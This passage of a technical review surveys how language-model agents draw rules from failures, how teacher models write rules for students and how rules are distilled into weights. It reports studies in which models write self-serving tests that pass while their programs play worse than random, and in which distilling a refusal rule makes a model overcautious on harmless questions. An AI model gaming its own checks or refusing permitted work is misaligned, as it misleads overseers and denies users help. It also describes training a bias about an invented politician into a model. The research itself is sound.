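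On a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and can open the files behind them. Its prompt includes instructions to open these files when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run. It also contains a warning that the explanation of a failed run rests on a guess that "is often wrong".

In one household simulation task, the agent has to look at a vase under a lamp. ExpeL, an older memory method, had produced a rule that such tasks end once the object is beside a lit lamp. An agent following the rule switched on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and wrongly declared the task done. In one of the runs used to produce the rule, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked it up. The runs behind this rule were all successful, so successes can also be attributed to the wrong cause.

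To see how common such cases were, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures by an agent using various kinds of memory, all on tasks it had solved in three out of three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 52% of the failures to a lesson or other memory item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these cases the item itself was wrong. In most of the others, the agent had applied a valid item outside its scope, misused it or overlooked a better one.

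The agent's average score across eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. On tasks it usually solved without memory, the agent failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the sources as well. Rerunning it without memory gave a failure rate of 9.7% on these tasks, so a good deal of this is ordinary variation between runs. Access to the sources raised the cost per task by about 17%.

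The sources helped less consistently when the lessons came only from failed runs. They cut the failure rate on usually solved tasks from 9.3% to 7.1% in a set of crafting tasks, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% in a set of science tasks. Even when the agent never opened a source, it did better with WikiTrace than with the lessons alone, by 0.6 to 12.4 points, and reported using fewer lessons. Some of WikiTrace's overall advantage may therefore come from the warning in the prompt making the agent more selective, rather than from the evidence. A link to an observation can confirm that something happened, but not that it caused the failure.

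### When the teacher is a stronger model

In the experiments by Fang, Nakayashiki, Lee and their colleagues, models wrote lessons for themselves. None of these experiments tested a stronger model writing lessons for a weaker one, so the effects may differ in size in that setting.

A single run still provides too little evidence when the teacher is a stronger model. The teacher can reason better about the log, but it can't tell from one failure whether a tool failed by chance or was broken without the tool's record or further attempts. The same is true of a student's own errors, since a model can get a question wrong once and right the next nine times. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of robot tasks, distinguishes slips, such as a missed grasp, which a retry usually fixes, from traps, such as a lock that only opens anticlockwise, where repeating the same action keeps failing.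 A developer can separate many slips from traps by running the student several times before asking the teacher for a rule. Most of the methods in the previous section skip this step and treat each wrong answer as something to explain.

An instruction that presupposes a fault is likely to cause problems for a teacher too, especially one that sees only the student's errors. A strong model may resist it better, as Opus, Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol did in Nakayashiki's experiment. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found misattributed failures in roughly a quarter to a half of the updates they checked by hand. They report that stronger models generally made fewer such errors. But general strength is a poor guide to which model to choose. Of the 11 models in Nakayashiki's experiment, Qwen 3.8 Max was the worst affected,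 while the small Claude Haiku 5.5 was among the least affected.

A stronger model can also add errors when it writes the notes. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write session notes in place of an 8-billion-weight model, but kept the small model as the reader. The small model's arithmetic score rose from 0.38 to 0.88 with one memory system, but fell from 0.25 to 0.12 with another, which extracts separate facts. With that second system, the number of invented figures per memory also rose from about 26 to 32. The test had only 24 cases, and the notes were not failure analyses. Still, it suggests that keeping the source available is worthwhile even when a good model writes the notes.

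A separate teacher may not share the student's misunderstanding. But it is also an outside reviewer, and Li and colleagues' models blamed the agent more often in that role. The teacher might therefore write a rule to correct the student when the real problem was a vague question or a faulty tool.

The student's weakness also matters. Because each of Nakayashiki's models read its own lessons, the results don't show whether Qwen wrote worse lessons than Opus or misapplied reasonable ones. Giving Opus's lessons to Qwen would help distinguish these explanations. If misapplication is the main problem, a better teacher would help only by stating the limits of each rule so clearly that the student can't miss them. Even a correct diagnosis may not be enough for a weaker student. In *LEAF*, revealing the hidden cause removed most of the remaining errors of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but weaker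 models also had trouble carrying out the repair.

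## Testing a rule before the smaller model learns it

A rule can come from a wrong diagnosis, or from a correct one and still confuse the student that reads it. It is best to find this out before training, while the developer can still delete the rule. The available checks differ a lot in strength and cost. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
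| The writer's own opinion | Only the model | Harm that the writer doesn't notice |
| Repair of the original failure | That case and its correct answer | Harm to other cases |
| Average score on validation tasks | Tasks with trustworthy scores | Which rule caused a change, and whether it was luck |
| Runs with and without the rule, assigned at random | Many scored runs | Small effects, and effects on unfamiliar tasks |

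### The writer's own opinion

In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the playbook method mentioned earlier, a model reads each run and tags the rules that affected it as helpful or harmful. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared such tags with the rules' measured effects. Three open models wrote rules from their own runs in a simulated online shop, a simulated household and AppWorld. The researchers grouped the rules by topic and measured each group's effect with an experiment described below. Across 81 groups, the rank correlation between tags and effects was only 0.21, where 1 means that both rank the groups in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

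One AppWorld rule told the agent always to give a concrete, non-empty answer when ending a task, but many AppWorld tasks expect no answer. Qwen3.8-27B gave one on 69.0% of those tasks when its prompt included the group of rules containing this one, and on 37.5% when it didn't. The group lowered overall success by an estimated 31.8 points. The model had tagged this rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. Every task ends with this step, so the model tagged the rule in all of them, but it had no matching runs without the rule to compare.

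The model did not write such a rule when it was given the result of each automatic test, instead of only whether the task had passed. Better tags might not have been enough. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B mostly tagged its harmful rules as harmful, but in the online shop its rule sets averaged only 29.5 even after being cut down according to the tags, compared with 43.8 with no rules.

High scores on tests a model writes for its own work don't guarantee that the work is good, even though such tests look more objective. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs, and revise both over ten rounds. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs played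 worse than a player choosing moves at random.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden check that compared each new program with the current one and reported only whether the new program was accepted. On the game Breakout, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Some of the gain came simply from being able to keep an old version. With equal numbers of proposals, four models averaged 7.7 with nothing to block a change, 13.9 when their own tests could block one and 15.4 with the hidden check. Five of six models did worse when shown the hidden scores after a rejection. So a developer should be careful about showing a teacher its validation scores after every round, since the teacher may start writing rules to suit those scores.

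### Repairing the failure that prompted the rule

In Boateng and colleagues' method, retrying the failed question with the new rule in the prompt was optional. *RIMRULE* requires this retry and keeps a rule only if the result improves. The rule must also have an if–then form and stay within a length limit. If a rule repairs only part of a failed run, the model proposes more rules until the run is correct or the model finds nothing else to fix.

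ToolHop is a set of problems that take several tool calls. One problem was to name the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. The agent asked a genealogy tool for the grandfather directly, and the tool found no data. The rule drawn from this failure was to find intermediate relatives first, which in this case meant looking up the mother and then her father.

A model next translates each rule into symbols with five fields: the topic, the circumstances, the action, the priority and the type of tool. The rule about relatives, for example, gets the topic FAMILIAL_RELATIONSHIP and an action that includes DECOMPOSE_QUERY. Differences in wording no longer affect a rule's length, and rules with the same meaning are easier to compare. The symbols also help find the relevant rules for a new question, but the student reads those rules in ordinary language.

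The rules still overlap, and many are too specific. *RIMRULE* reduces them using minimum description length, a principle that prefers whichever explanation gives the shortest total description of the rules and the data. A rule has to save more in describing the data than it costs to write down. Here the data are the failures, each marked as corrected or not. For a rule set H, the total is

MDL(H) = α Σ ℓ(r) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)],

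where ℓ(r) is the number of symbols in rule r, α is the price per symbol, n is the number of failures and k is how many of them the rule set corrects.

Suppose a rule set corrects 40 of 50 failures. Describing those outcomes takes 36.1 bits. One rule has six symbols, and each counts as half a bit, so deleting the rule saves 3 bits. If the remaining rules still correct 39 failures, the outcomes take 38.0 bits. The total for rules and outcomes falls by about 1.1 bits, so the program deletes the rule. If they correct only 37, the outcomes take 41.3 bits, so the total rises and the program keeps the rule. The program can also generalise a rule if that shortens the total, for example by replacing the name of one tool with a category of tools. It repeats these edits until none of them shortens the total.

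The formula gives odd results if the rules correct fewer than half of the failures. If they correct 20 of 50, losing one correction slightly shortens the description of the outcomes, because a list of almost all failures can also be described briefly. According to *RIMRULE*, the program avoids the extreme case of correcting nothing because it starts with rules that already work well.

A more practical weakness is that the repair check and the formula both use only failures. A rule that spoils answers the student would have got right costs nothing at either stage. Ren and colleagues' gate, by contrast, <br>

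## Training a model to follow rules it no longer sees

A rule that has passed its tests still takes up room in every prompt, and a weak student may fail to apply it. Training the student to behave as the rule says avoids both problems, but leaves the developer without a list of rules to read or delete from. The developer can use rules to produce better demonstrations, then remove the rules from the demonstrations before training the student. The teacher can also turn failures into lessons or repaired attempts. Alternatively, the student can learn to match, word by word, a copy of a model that has the rules in its prompt.

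### Deleting the hints before training

*Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei, 2026) tested hint removal on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The student, a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters, first attempted 1,200 training tasks in each environment. GPT-4o read every failed run and wrote one to four hints of at most 120 characters, with placeholders instead of names. One hint was to make sure "the {container} is open" before putting an object inside.

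The student then attempted training tasks. For each one, a small model picked three relevant hints to go at the top of the student's prompt. A program kept the successful runs and deleted the hints from their transcripts, and the student trained on the edited versions. In such a transcript, the agent opens a cabinet before putting a mug inside, but the hint explaining why is gone.

The household figures below are percentages of tasks completed, and the shopping figures are scores out of 100. Each figure is an average over two ways of prompting the agent.

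| Student and test | Untrained | Untrained, hints in prompt | Trained on runs made without hints | Trained on runs made with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, household | 79.9 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| 14 billion, shopping | 60.9 | 67.1 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| 7 billion, household | 26.5 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 73.9 |
| 7 billion, shopping | 28.1 | 18.5 | 54.4 | 61.0 |

Training on any successful runs helped, so the last two columns are the fairest measure of the hints' effect. For the larger model, the hints added 5.6 points on household tasks and almost nothing on shopping tasks. For the smaller model, they added 11.2 and 6.7 points, respectively. Each result comes from a single training run, tested on 134 household tasks or 100 shopping tasks, so the 5.6-point gain is only seven or eight tasks. An agent with hints may also succeed more often during training, which would give the student more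 successful runs to learn from, or runs on harder tasks.

In the shop, the smaller model did worse when it read the hints, apparently because they pushed it towards the wrong product attributes or overly narrow searches. Yet it scored highest after training on the better runs it had produced with those same hints. The program had discarded the runs that the hints made worse, so a bad hint does less damage in training than in a prompt, as long as the damage lowers the run's score.

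*PROOF-Gen* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) drops the requirement that guidance apply to more than one case. Its method, developed at Apple, writes a separate cheat sheet for each failed task and discards it once the task succeeds. In the main experiment, GPT-4o acted as a telephone company's support agent and completed 158 of 2,171 training tasks. Most of its failed runs contained more than half of the right tool calls but missed a decisive one.

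For each failure, GPT-5.1 read the log and the results of the automatic checks, then wrote a cheat sheet for GPT-4o, which started the task again. This could repeat for up to ten rounds. The cheat sheets were often 7,000 to 9,000 characters long. One dealt with a customer abroad who couldn't send picture messages. The agent was supposed to find the line that matched the customer's number, check the data allowance, turn on roaming both in the account and on the phone, and test the messages after each change.

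Of 300 failures, GPT-4o recovered 279, including 15 that it passed on a second try without a cheat sheet. On a separate set of 82 failures, it recovered 80 with cheat sheets written by GPT-5.1 but only 20 with cheat sheets it wrote itself.

Two small students, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, did not complete more tasks after training only on the 158 runs that GPT-4o had passed unaided. With the recovered runs added, Qwen3-4B's success rate on 114 held-out tasks rose from 13.2% before training to 52.9%, and Gemma's rose from 23.1% to 33.3%. GPT-4o scored 20.5%. But the larger training set had almost three times as many runs, and no student trained on an equal number of unaided runs for comparison. Some held-out tasks may also share a template with training tasks. On a separate test of function calling, GPT-4o recovered only 89 of 264 failures, and the students gained 7.2 and 1.9 points.

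At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 completed 250 of the 300 tasks without a cheat sheet. Ta and colleagues still kept GPT-4o as the agent, partly to save money and partly to preserve its way of talking to customers. GPT-4o's typical reply was about 250 characters with or without a cheat sheet, while GPT-5.1's was almost four times as long.

A cheat sheet could also contain an answer that the agent should have looked up. If GPT-4o used an account number from its cheat sheet, the student's training data would include a number with no visible source, and the student might learn to invent one. Two Claude models checked 90 runs for this. One found no problems, and the other flagged two runs, which the researchers dismissed as false alarms. In one, the agent had three lines to choose from and went straight to L1002, and the customer's number ended in 2002. The researchers call this a plausible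 shortcut, but a student that learned it would sometimes open the wrong line. Only 15 of the 90 runs used cheat sheets by GPT-5.1, and the Claude models had instructions to ignore breaches of company policy.

### Turning failures into lessons and repairs

Ibrahim and Ta discarded the failed runs after using them to produce successful ones. Other methods put the failure, or an explanation of it, into the training text. In an early example, *LLMs-as-Instructors* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a stronger model repeatedly analyzed a smaller model's errors and wrote new training data tailored to them. The stronger model analyzed only wrong answers in one version and compared them with right answers in another.

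*Failures are Treasures* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes the second idea further with P-BRIDGE, a method that produces two kinds of training example. For the first kind, the teacher, Qwen3-32B, finds the step where the student's attempt went wrong and briefly describes the error. It keeps the student's work up to that point and continues from there, first acknowledging the mistake and saying it will correct it. The teacher writes five continuations, and a program picks a correct one with few steps and short actions. During training, the student reads its own earlier steps but learns to produce only the teacher's continuation.

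For the second kind, the teacher compares the failed attempt with a successful one and writes a rule of the form "When solving [Task Type], I should [Strategy] rather than [Error Pattern]." It inserts the rule into the successful attempt. Here the rule stays in the text during training, so the student learns to write it out itself. In one published example, the untrained student keeps misusing a Python date function despite repeated error messages. After training, it begins with a strategy and switches to a web search.

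Training on fewer than 2,000 examples raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where each question requires several facts, from 6.2% to 34.2%. The low starting figure exaggerates the gain because it comes from asking the model to act as an agent with tools. The same model scored 26.8% when it simply reasoned step by step. On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.0% as a trained agent but 65.8% with plain step-by-step reasoning and no training.

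The comparison with ordinary distillation is more favourable. Qwen3-0.6B trained on the teacher's successful runs reached only 26.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It also recovered from just 7% of explicit errors, such as code that failed to run. P-BRIDGE raised this recovery rate substantially, though a recovery counted even if the final answer was wrong.

The written rules seem to have helped. For Qwen3-1.7B, leaving out the examples with rules lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 48.2% to 42.4%, while leaving out the repaired attempts lowered it only to 47.6%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the repaired attempts mattered more. But the variant without rules apparently also lost the successful attempts that contained them, so the effect of the rules can't be separated from the effect of seeing them demonstrated.

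*QVAC Genesis III* turns failures into much more text, about 83 billion tokens. In a published example, the student chose "Harvest Moon" instead of "Buck Moon" as the traditional name for July's full moon. The teacher, QwQ-32B, wrote a short textbook passage that attributed the mistake to two likely misconceptions, about when the harvest moon occurs and about the word "harvest". The excerpt of the student's response contains only the letter of its choice, so the student may have had either misconception or simply guessed.

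For questions that the student answered correctly, the teacher explained why each option was right or wrong. *QVAC Genesis III* compared these explanations with the failure analyses by training a new model with 1.7 billion weights on each. The model trained on explanations of correct answers did better in 18 of 19 science and maths subjects, averaging 30.3% against 23.3% for the model trained on failure analyses. Both scores are poor, since guessing among four options gives 25%. The model trained on failure analyses named a single option in only 78% of its responses, against 99% for the other. Among those responses, both were right about 30% of the time, so the difference in this test seems to come mostly from how often each model named a single option. The set of failure analyses was also a quarter smaller and dealt with harder questions.

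QwQ-32B also wrote the questions and the answer key. If the key was wrong, a correct student answer would count as a failure, and the teacher would write a lesson against it. No subject expert has checked the explanations yet.

### Matching a copy that sees the rules

A student can also learn directly from how a rule changes a model's probabilities. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) called this rule distillation in *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*. They invented an arithmetic operation, "@@@", that adds two numbers and then adds 1. They gave one copy of a 13-billion-weight model this rule with each problem, gave another copy only the problem, and trained the second copy to match the first.

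When trained on 32 examples to match only the probabilities of the output words, the student solved 28.2% of new problems. When it also had to match the first copy's hidden states, the numbers that a network computes between input and output, it solved 97.4%. The researchers first had to train the copy that saw the rule on answers they had corrected, because the original model often misapplied rules in its prompt.

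Ye and colleagues let the student write its own answers, so that it learns from the situations it gets itself into. Their method, on-policy context distillation, adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σₜ D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ].

Here x is a question, c is the text that the student should absorb, such as a rule set, and y is the student's answer to x, written without seeing c. The answer is |y| tokens long, and y_<t is the part before position t. π_θ gives the student's probabilities for the next token, and π_T gives those of the teacher copy, which sees the same partial answer but also has c in its prompt. The sum adds the differences between the two over all positions, dividing by |y| gives the average per token, and E averages over questions and answers.

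The difference at each position is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where v runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

Take the student that added 3 litres to 250 millilitres, and suppose it has just written "To find the total, first". It gives the next word "add" a probability of 0.8 and "convert" a probability of 0.2. A copy with the rule about units in its prompt gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

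0.8 log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.7) = 0.785 − 0.251 = 0.534.

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.5 for each word, the divergence falls to 0.087. The student is now more likely to convert the units, although the rule has never been in its input. If it writes "add", that word also becomes part of the copy's input, and the copy's probabilities for the next word can guide the student back to converting the units.

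The order of p and q matters. Suppose the copy starts its answers in one of two ways, each half the time, and the student always uses the same one. With the student's probabilities first, as in the formula above, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. With the copy's probabilities first, it is infinite, because the student never uses one of the copy's two starts. Putting the copy first pushes a small model to spread its probability over everything the copy might write, including answers that the small model can't complete. Earlier context distillation used this order, with answers that the copy had written.

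Ye and colleagues compared the two approaches using lessons that a model had written from its own attempts. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% without the lessons and 77.6% with them in its prompt. After training, it scored 78.5% with the earlier method and 79.7% with the on-policy one. On Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a small grid without falling into a hole, Qwen3-1.7B scored 6.3%, 20.2%, 22.9% and 26.5% in the same four conditions. The researchers saved the model every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test score, which inflates the scores of both trained models.

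The on-policy method also did less harm to the student's general ability to follow instructions. After the Frozen Lake training, its score on a test of this ability fell from 67.3% to 67.1%, compared with 65.1% under the earlier method. But the method worked much better when the copy stayed fixed. Accuracy on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban was 53.9% with a fixed copy and 18.8% with one that changed along with the student.

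A developer needs the copy's probabilities for this kind of training, but a different model can write the rules. A closed commercial model could therefore write them while an open model acts as the copy.

In *SIEVE*, Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) tested whether a student model could absorb many rules at once. They wrote 30 discount rules for an invented shop and asked the model for the final price of a shopping cart. For example, a senior citizen who spends $275 qualifies for both 15% and 10% off the total, but only the largest percentage discount on the total counts. The rules were arbitrary, so the model couldn't have known them beforehand.

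SIEVE starts with the rules and just three sample questions. A model picks a few rules that might go together, writes a new question they would apply to, and then checks all 30 rules to mark the ones the question needs. It answers with only those rules in its prompt. The student then learns to match the model's probabilities for that answer without seeing any rules. This is context distillation but not on-policy training, since the student doesn't write the answers it learns from.

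Trained on only the three sample questions, Qwen3-8B got 3% of the prices right. With about 8,000 generated questions, it reached 30% when the copy's prompt contained all 30 rules and 36% when it contained only the relevant ones. The 36% was better than the untrained model's score with all the rules in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5% right when it could read the rules, so its copy provided little useful to match, and the trained model got 3.4%.

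### What to show the copy

Rules are only one kind of privileged information. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds on household tasks, AppWorld and customer service for a shop. The extra text could be the record of a successful run, a summary of that run, a skill containing strategies and an analysis of mistakes, or a checklist of requirements drawn from a successful run and one of the student's failures. The student and the copy were the same model.

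Complete runs generally helped more than any of the shorter texts. Among the shorter texts, skills were usually best, which suggests that analyzing mistakes adds something to a plain summary. But the results varied with the student model. For a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length, extra detail often reduced the gain, perhaps because it disrupted a method that already worked.

The choice of model also mattered more for writing hints than for supplying complete runs. For the ordinary Qwen3-4B on household tasks, hints by GLM-5.2 beat hints by Qwen3.7-Plus by up to 36 points, but the difference for complete runs was at most 3.2 points. A model that writes a hint chooses what to leave out, but when the student is given a complete run, that selection happens during training. The student could also write useful hints for itself when it had a successful run to work from.

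Choosing among such texts by how much each one improves the copy's own score can be misleading. In the household tasks, the copy sometimes jumped to the final action of the successful run without taking the steps that led there. It scored well, but the student couldn't learn how to get to that point. For two of the three students on those tasks, texts that helped the copy more tended to help the student less.

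Zou and colleagues propose checking whether the text changes the copy's probabilities where the student makes mistakes. In the example about units, the student wrote "add" with a probability of 0.8 and the copy gave it 0.3, so the text lowered the word's log probability by log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. Subtracting the average at the same step of other attempts at the problem, say 0.10, gives a contrast of 0.88. Across all nine combinations of student and test, higher contrast correlated with better results after training, but the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. The measure also depends on a judge model marking the mistaken steps correctly.

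### When the guidance is wrong

Training the student only on successful runs filters out hints that lead to failure. Training it to match a copy does not, because the student learns to agree with the copy whether or not the copy is right.

The lessons in Ye and colleagues' maths experiment came from a model that had no feedback on whether its solutions were correct. The trained student scored 79.7% with lessons chosen at random and 80.9% with the set that had done best on validation problems. On the game Frozen Lake, the scores were 26.5% and 38.3%. Even unchecked lessons helped on average, but checking them first raised the Frozen Lake score by nearly 12 points. One of the sample lessons for Frozen Lake describes the squares marked H as walls, when they are holes. An agent that follows this lesson will still avoid those squares, so its score wouldn't reveal the error.

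A wrong solution to a maths problem may do less harm when it is given only to the copy than when the student trains on it directly. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student to reproduce the wrong solution word for word. A student trained to match the copy writes its own solution, and the wrong one affects the student only as far as the copy relies on it. If the copy can do the maths, it may detect the error and solve the problem as it would have without the wrong solution.

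That reasoning doesn't easily apply to false rules. A model can't tell from a rule's wording alone whether a tool is unreliable or a type of request is dangerous, whereas it can check a mathematical solution line by line. Mistakes in separate solutions also tend to differ, so they may partly cancel out over many problems, while a false rule biases the student in the same direction every time it applies. The copy is also supposed to obey a rule, but it can treat a solution as a suggestion. Even wrong examples can do harm. Zou and colleagues found that a student's own failed attempts were far worse as privileged information than its successful ones, even though they changed the copy's probabilities more.

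Yang and colleagues showed that a model can absorb an arbitrary instruction, whether or not it is justified. They invented a president called Bob and a rule to respond negatively to questions about his environmental policies and positively to questions about his other politics. The model never responded negatively about the environment before training, but did so in 83.8% of cases after rule distillation with 64 examples.

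The negative attitude also spread to Bob's other politics, where positive responses fell from 96.0% to 72.6%. Training on a rule about refusing harmful requests disguised as role-play had a similar effect. The trained model refused 91.0% of these requests, up from 2.0%, but its helpful answers to harmless questions fell from 97.0% to 73.8%. The copy that could see the rule also answered only 73.8% of the harmless questions, so the trained model had probably learned its excessive caution from that copy.

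### Whether the student absorbed the rule

A higher score after training doesn't show that the student learned the rule. Ye and colleagues' trained models beat untrained models that had lessons in their prompts, but the trained models had also practised on thousands of extra problems. The student might also have learned a habit that happens to fit the test. In the function-calling test, some tasks withhold a tool at first, then add it with a fixed message that doesn't name it. The untrained Gemma almost never used the new tool and completed 1 of 200 such tasks. After training on the recovered runs, it completed 43, but most of the 200 tasks had been used in training. Gemma may have learned to look for new tools, or only to call something whenever that message appears.

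The rule for "@@@" allows a cleaner test, because the right answer is known for any pair of numbers. Yang and colleagues trained students on numbers of one or two digits and tested them on numbers of three or four. Students that learned from the rule did better on the longer numbers than students that learned only from examples. A third group trained with the rule in the prompt and did poorly when it was removed, so developers must test a student without the rule in its prompt to find out what it has learned.

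Putting the rules back in the prompt can also help show how much a trained student has absorbed. A student that has absorbed only some of the rules should improve when it can read them all, while one that has absorbed every rule should do about as well as before. But the rules could also make performance worse, either because training has changed the student in a way that makes them confusing or because the longer prompt distracts it. A developer should therefore test the trained student with and without the rules before putting them back as a precaution.

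## Whether rules from one model's errors help another model

A set of rules takes many failure analyses to produce, so developers want to use it with more than one model, such as when they replace an old model or run a cheap one beside an expensive one. But a rule drawn from one model's mistakes may correct a habit another model doesn't have, or require a step it can't carry out.

*MemCollab* (2026) traces the first problem to the records the rules come from. An agent's attempt at a task reflects both what the task requires and the agent's own style and shortcuts, so lessons drawn from it can contain both. Comparing a good attempt with a bad one at the same task should help separate them, because differences that don't affect success matter less in the comparison.

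### One rule, two models

Ren and colleagues found that refining a cheat sheet on one model's errors lowered the scores of four other models. They started with a plain cheat sheet drawn from worked examples of Big-Bench Hard tasks. A model then repeatedly revised the sheet after reading its own failures, and added case studies for the errors that remained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score over five tasks was 87.7% with the plain sheet and 84.0% with the refined one. GPT-4.1's average fell from 87.1% to 83.7%, Llama 3.3's from 78.3% to 75.7%, and Gemini 2.0's from 81.4% to 80.4%.

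The program tested each revision only on the model that had made the errors. It accepted a revision that fixed at least 20% of a sample of wrong answers and spoiled no more than 20% of a sample of right ones. For a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, an accepted revision could fix 4 of the 20 wrong answers and spoil 16 of the 80 right ones. The refined sheet may therefore have worked poorly for every model, including the one whose errors it was based on. That model's score is missing from the comparison.

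Even a sound rule can lower another model's score, as the formula in the first section implies. In that formula, π is the share of the questions where a rule comes into play that the model would otherwise get wrong, while f and r are the rule's rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones. Over N such questions, the number of right answers changes by

N [π f − (1 − π) r] = N [π (f + r) − r],

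which is positive exactly when π > r / (f + r). Ren and colleagues call π the rule's activation precision.

A rule with f = 0.5 and r = 0.1 fixes half of a model's wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones. It helps only if the model gets more than 0.1/0.6, or about one in six, of the relevant questions wrong. If the rule applies to 100 questions and the model would get 30 of them wrong, it fixes 15 answers and spoils 7, a gain of 8. If a stronger model would get only 10 of the same questions wrong, the rule fixes 5 answers and spoils 9, a loss of 4, even though f and r are the same.

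If a rule came into play on exactly the questions that the first model gets wrong, its activation precision for a second model would be the share of those questions that the second model also gets wrong. Comparing the two models' wrong answers can therefore give a developer early warning that rules may not transfer, before any rule is tested. A large overlap doesn't guarantee success, because f and r can also differ between the models. A weaker model might misread the rule and spoil more answers, which a developer could detect only by running the model with and without the rule. Similarly, a rule that helps a model with a bare prompt can hurt the same model once a good cheat sheet has removed most of the errors the rule was meant to fix.

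### Rules from shared mistakes

Ren and colleagues then designed a stricter method, Robust Failure, Conservative Repair (RFCR). GPT-4.1-mini supplies the errors and writes the rules, while two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, act as a panel. All three answer the same training questions with the plain cheat sheet, and a program sorts the results:

- Shared failures are questions that GPT-4.1-mini and at least one panel model get wrong.
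- Private failures are questions that only GPT-4.1-mini gets wrong.
- Easy questions are those that all three get right.

The program groups the shared failures by type of mistake. GPT-4.1-mini reads each group and writes several candidate rules. It also reads some private failures as examples of where the rule should not apply, since a rule that applied there could help only GPT-4.1-mini and might confuse models that already answer correctly. Each rule has four fields. In this format, the rule about units from the tank example might read:

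- RULE: Convert quantities to the same unit before adding them.
- USE WHEN: The question adds amounts given in different units.
- DO NOT USE WHEN: The question asks how many objects there are.
- CHECK: The answer is in the unit that the question asks for.

The third field would have prevented the mistake about the bags of flour.

Each candidate then has to pass an acceptance gate, which uses the 40% of training questions held back from the writing stage. The gate computes

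U = F − P − E − 0.05 L.

F is the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of shared failures that the rule fixes. P and E are the high ends of the intervals for the share of right answers that the rule turns wrong, with P covering the private failures and E the easy questions. L is the rule's length. F, P and E each come from the panel model with the worst result on that measure, and a rule passes only if U is above zero. For the main experiment, Ren and colleagues also rejected any rule that turned a right answer wrong during these checks.

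Small samples make it harder for a rule to pass. With 20 questions of each kind, P and E are each 0.16 even if the rule spoils no answers. If the rule fixes 12 of the 20 shared failures, F is 0.39, and the rule passes as long as the length penalty is small. If it fixes 10, F is 0.30 and the rule fails.

When no rule passes, the cheat sheet stays as it was. Only three of the 18 tasks Ren and colleagues tried ended up with new rules. Even on those tasks, GPT-4.1-mini is given a rule only when a program finds certain keywords in the question. Otherwise, the program keeps the answer the model gave with the plain cheat sheet.

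### How much the shared-failure rules helped

The main test used 100 questions from each of four tasks:

| Model | Plain cheat sheet | With the rules | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.50% | 71.25% | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.25% | 41.25% | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.00% | 53.75% | 13 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.75% | 76.50% | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.25% | 63.75% | 3 | 5 |

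For GPT-4.1-mini, the rules activated 39 times. One geometry rule accounted for six of the 11 fixes. It activated 12 times, 11 of them in cases where the model would otherwise have been wrong. Another geometry rule had an activation precision of only one in eight but still produced a fix. It made no correct answers wrong, so r and the threshold were both zero.

The gain of 2.75 points may overstate the benefit of the rules, because it was measured partly on questions that the researchers had used to adjust a rule about ambiguous pronouns. After seeing which answers the rule changed, they narrowed its trigger to questions containing one of two phrases. The rule then applied 15 times instead of 35 and fixed four answers instead of one. Narrowing a trigger can't produce new fixes by itself, so either the new version caught questions that the old one missed or the answers varied between runs.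 On 295 held-out questions, the rules applied 16 times and fixed four answers without making any correct answers wrong, a gain of 1.36 points.

The experiment provides little evidence that the rules help models that weren't used to choose them. Mistral and Qwen showed the two clearest gains among the other models, but both were on the panel used to decide which rules to keep, so their gains are not independent evidence. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash Lite were not on the panel, and their changes of +0.75 and −0.50 points are small enough to be due to chance.

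These four models also had a harder task than GPT-4.1-mini, because they saw the rules with every question and had to judge when to use them. In a separate test without a cheat sheet, showing GPT-4.1-mini the rules with every question fixed 78 wrong answers and spoiled 38 correct ones. When the program showed the rules only with the 132 questions that matched, they fixed 54 answers and spoiled none.

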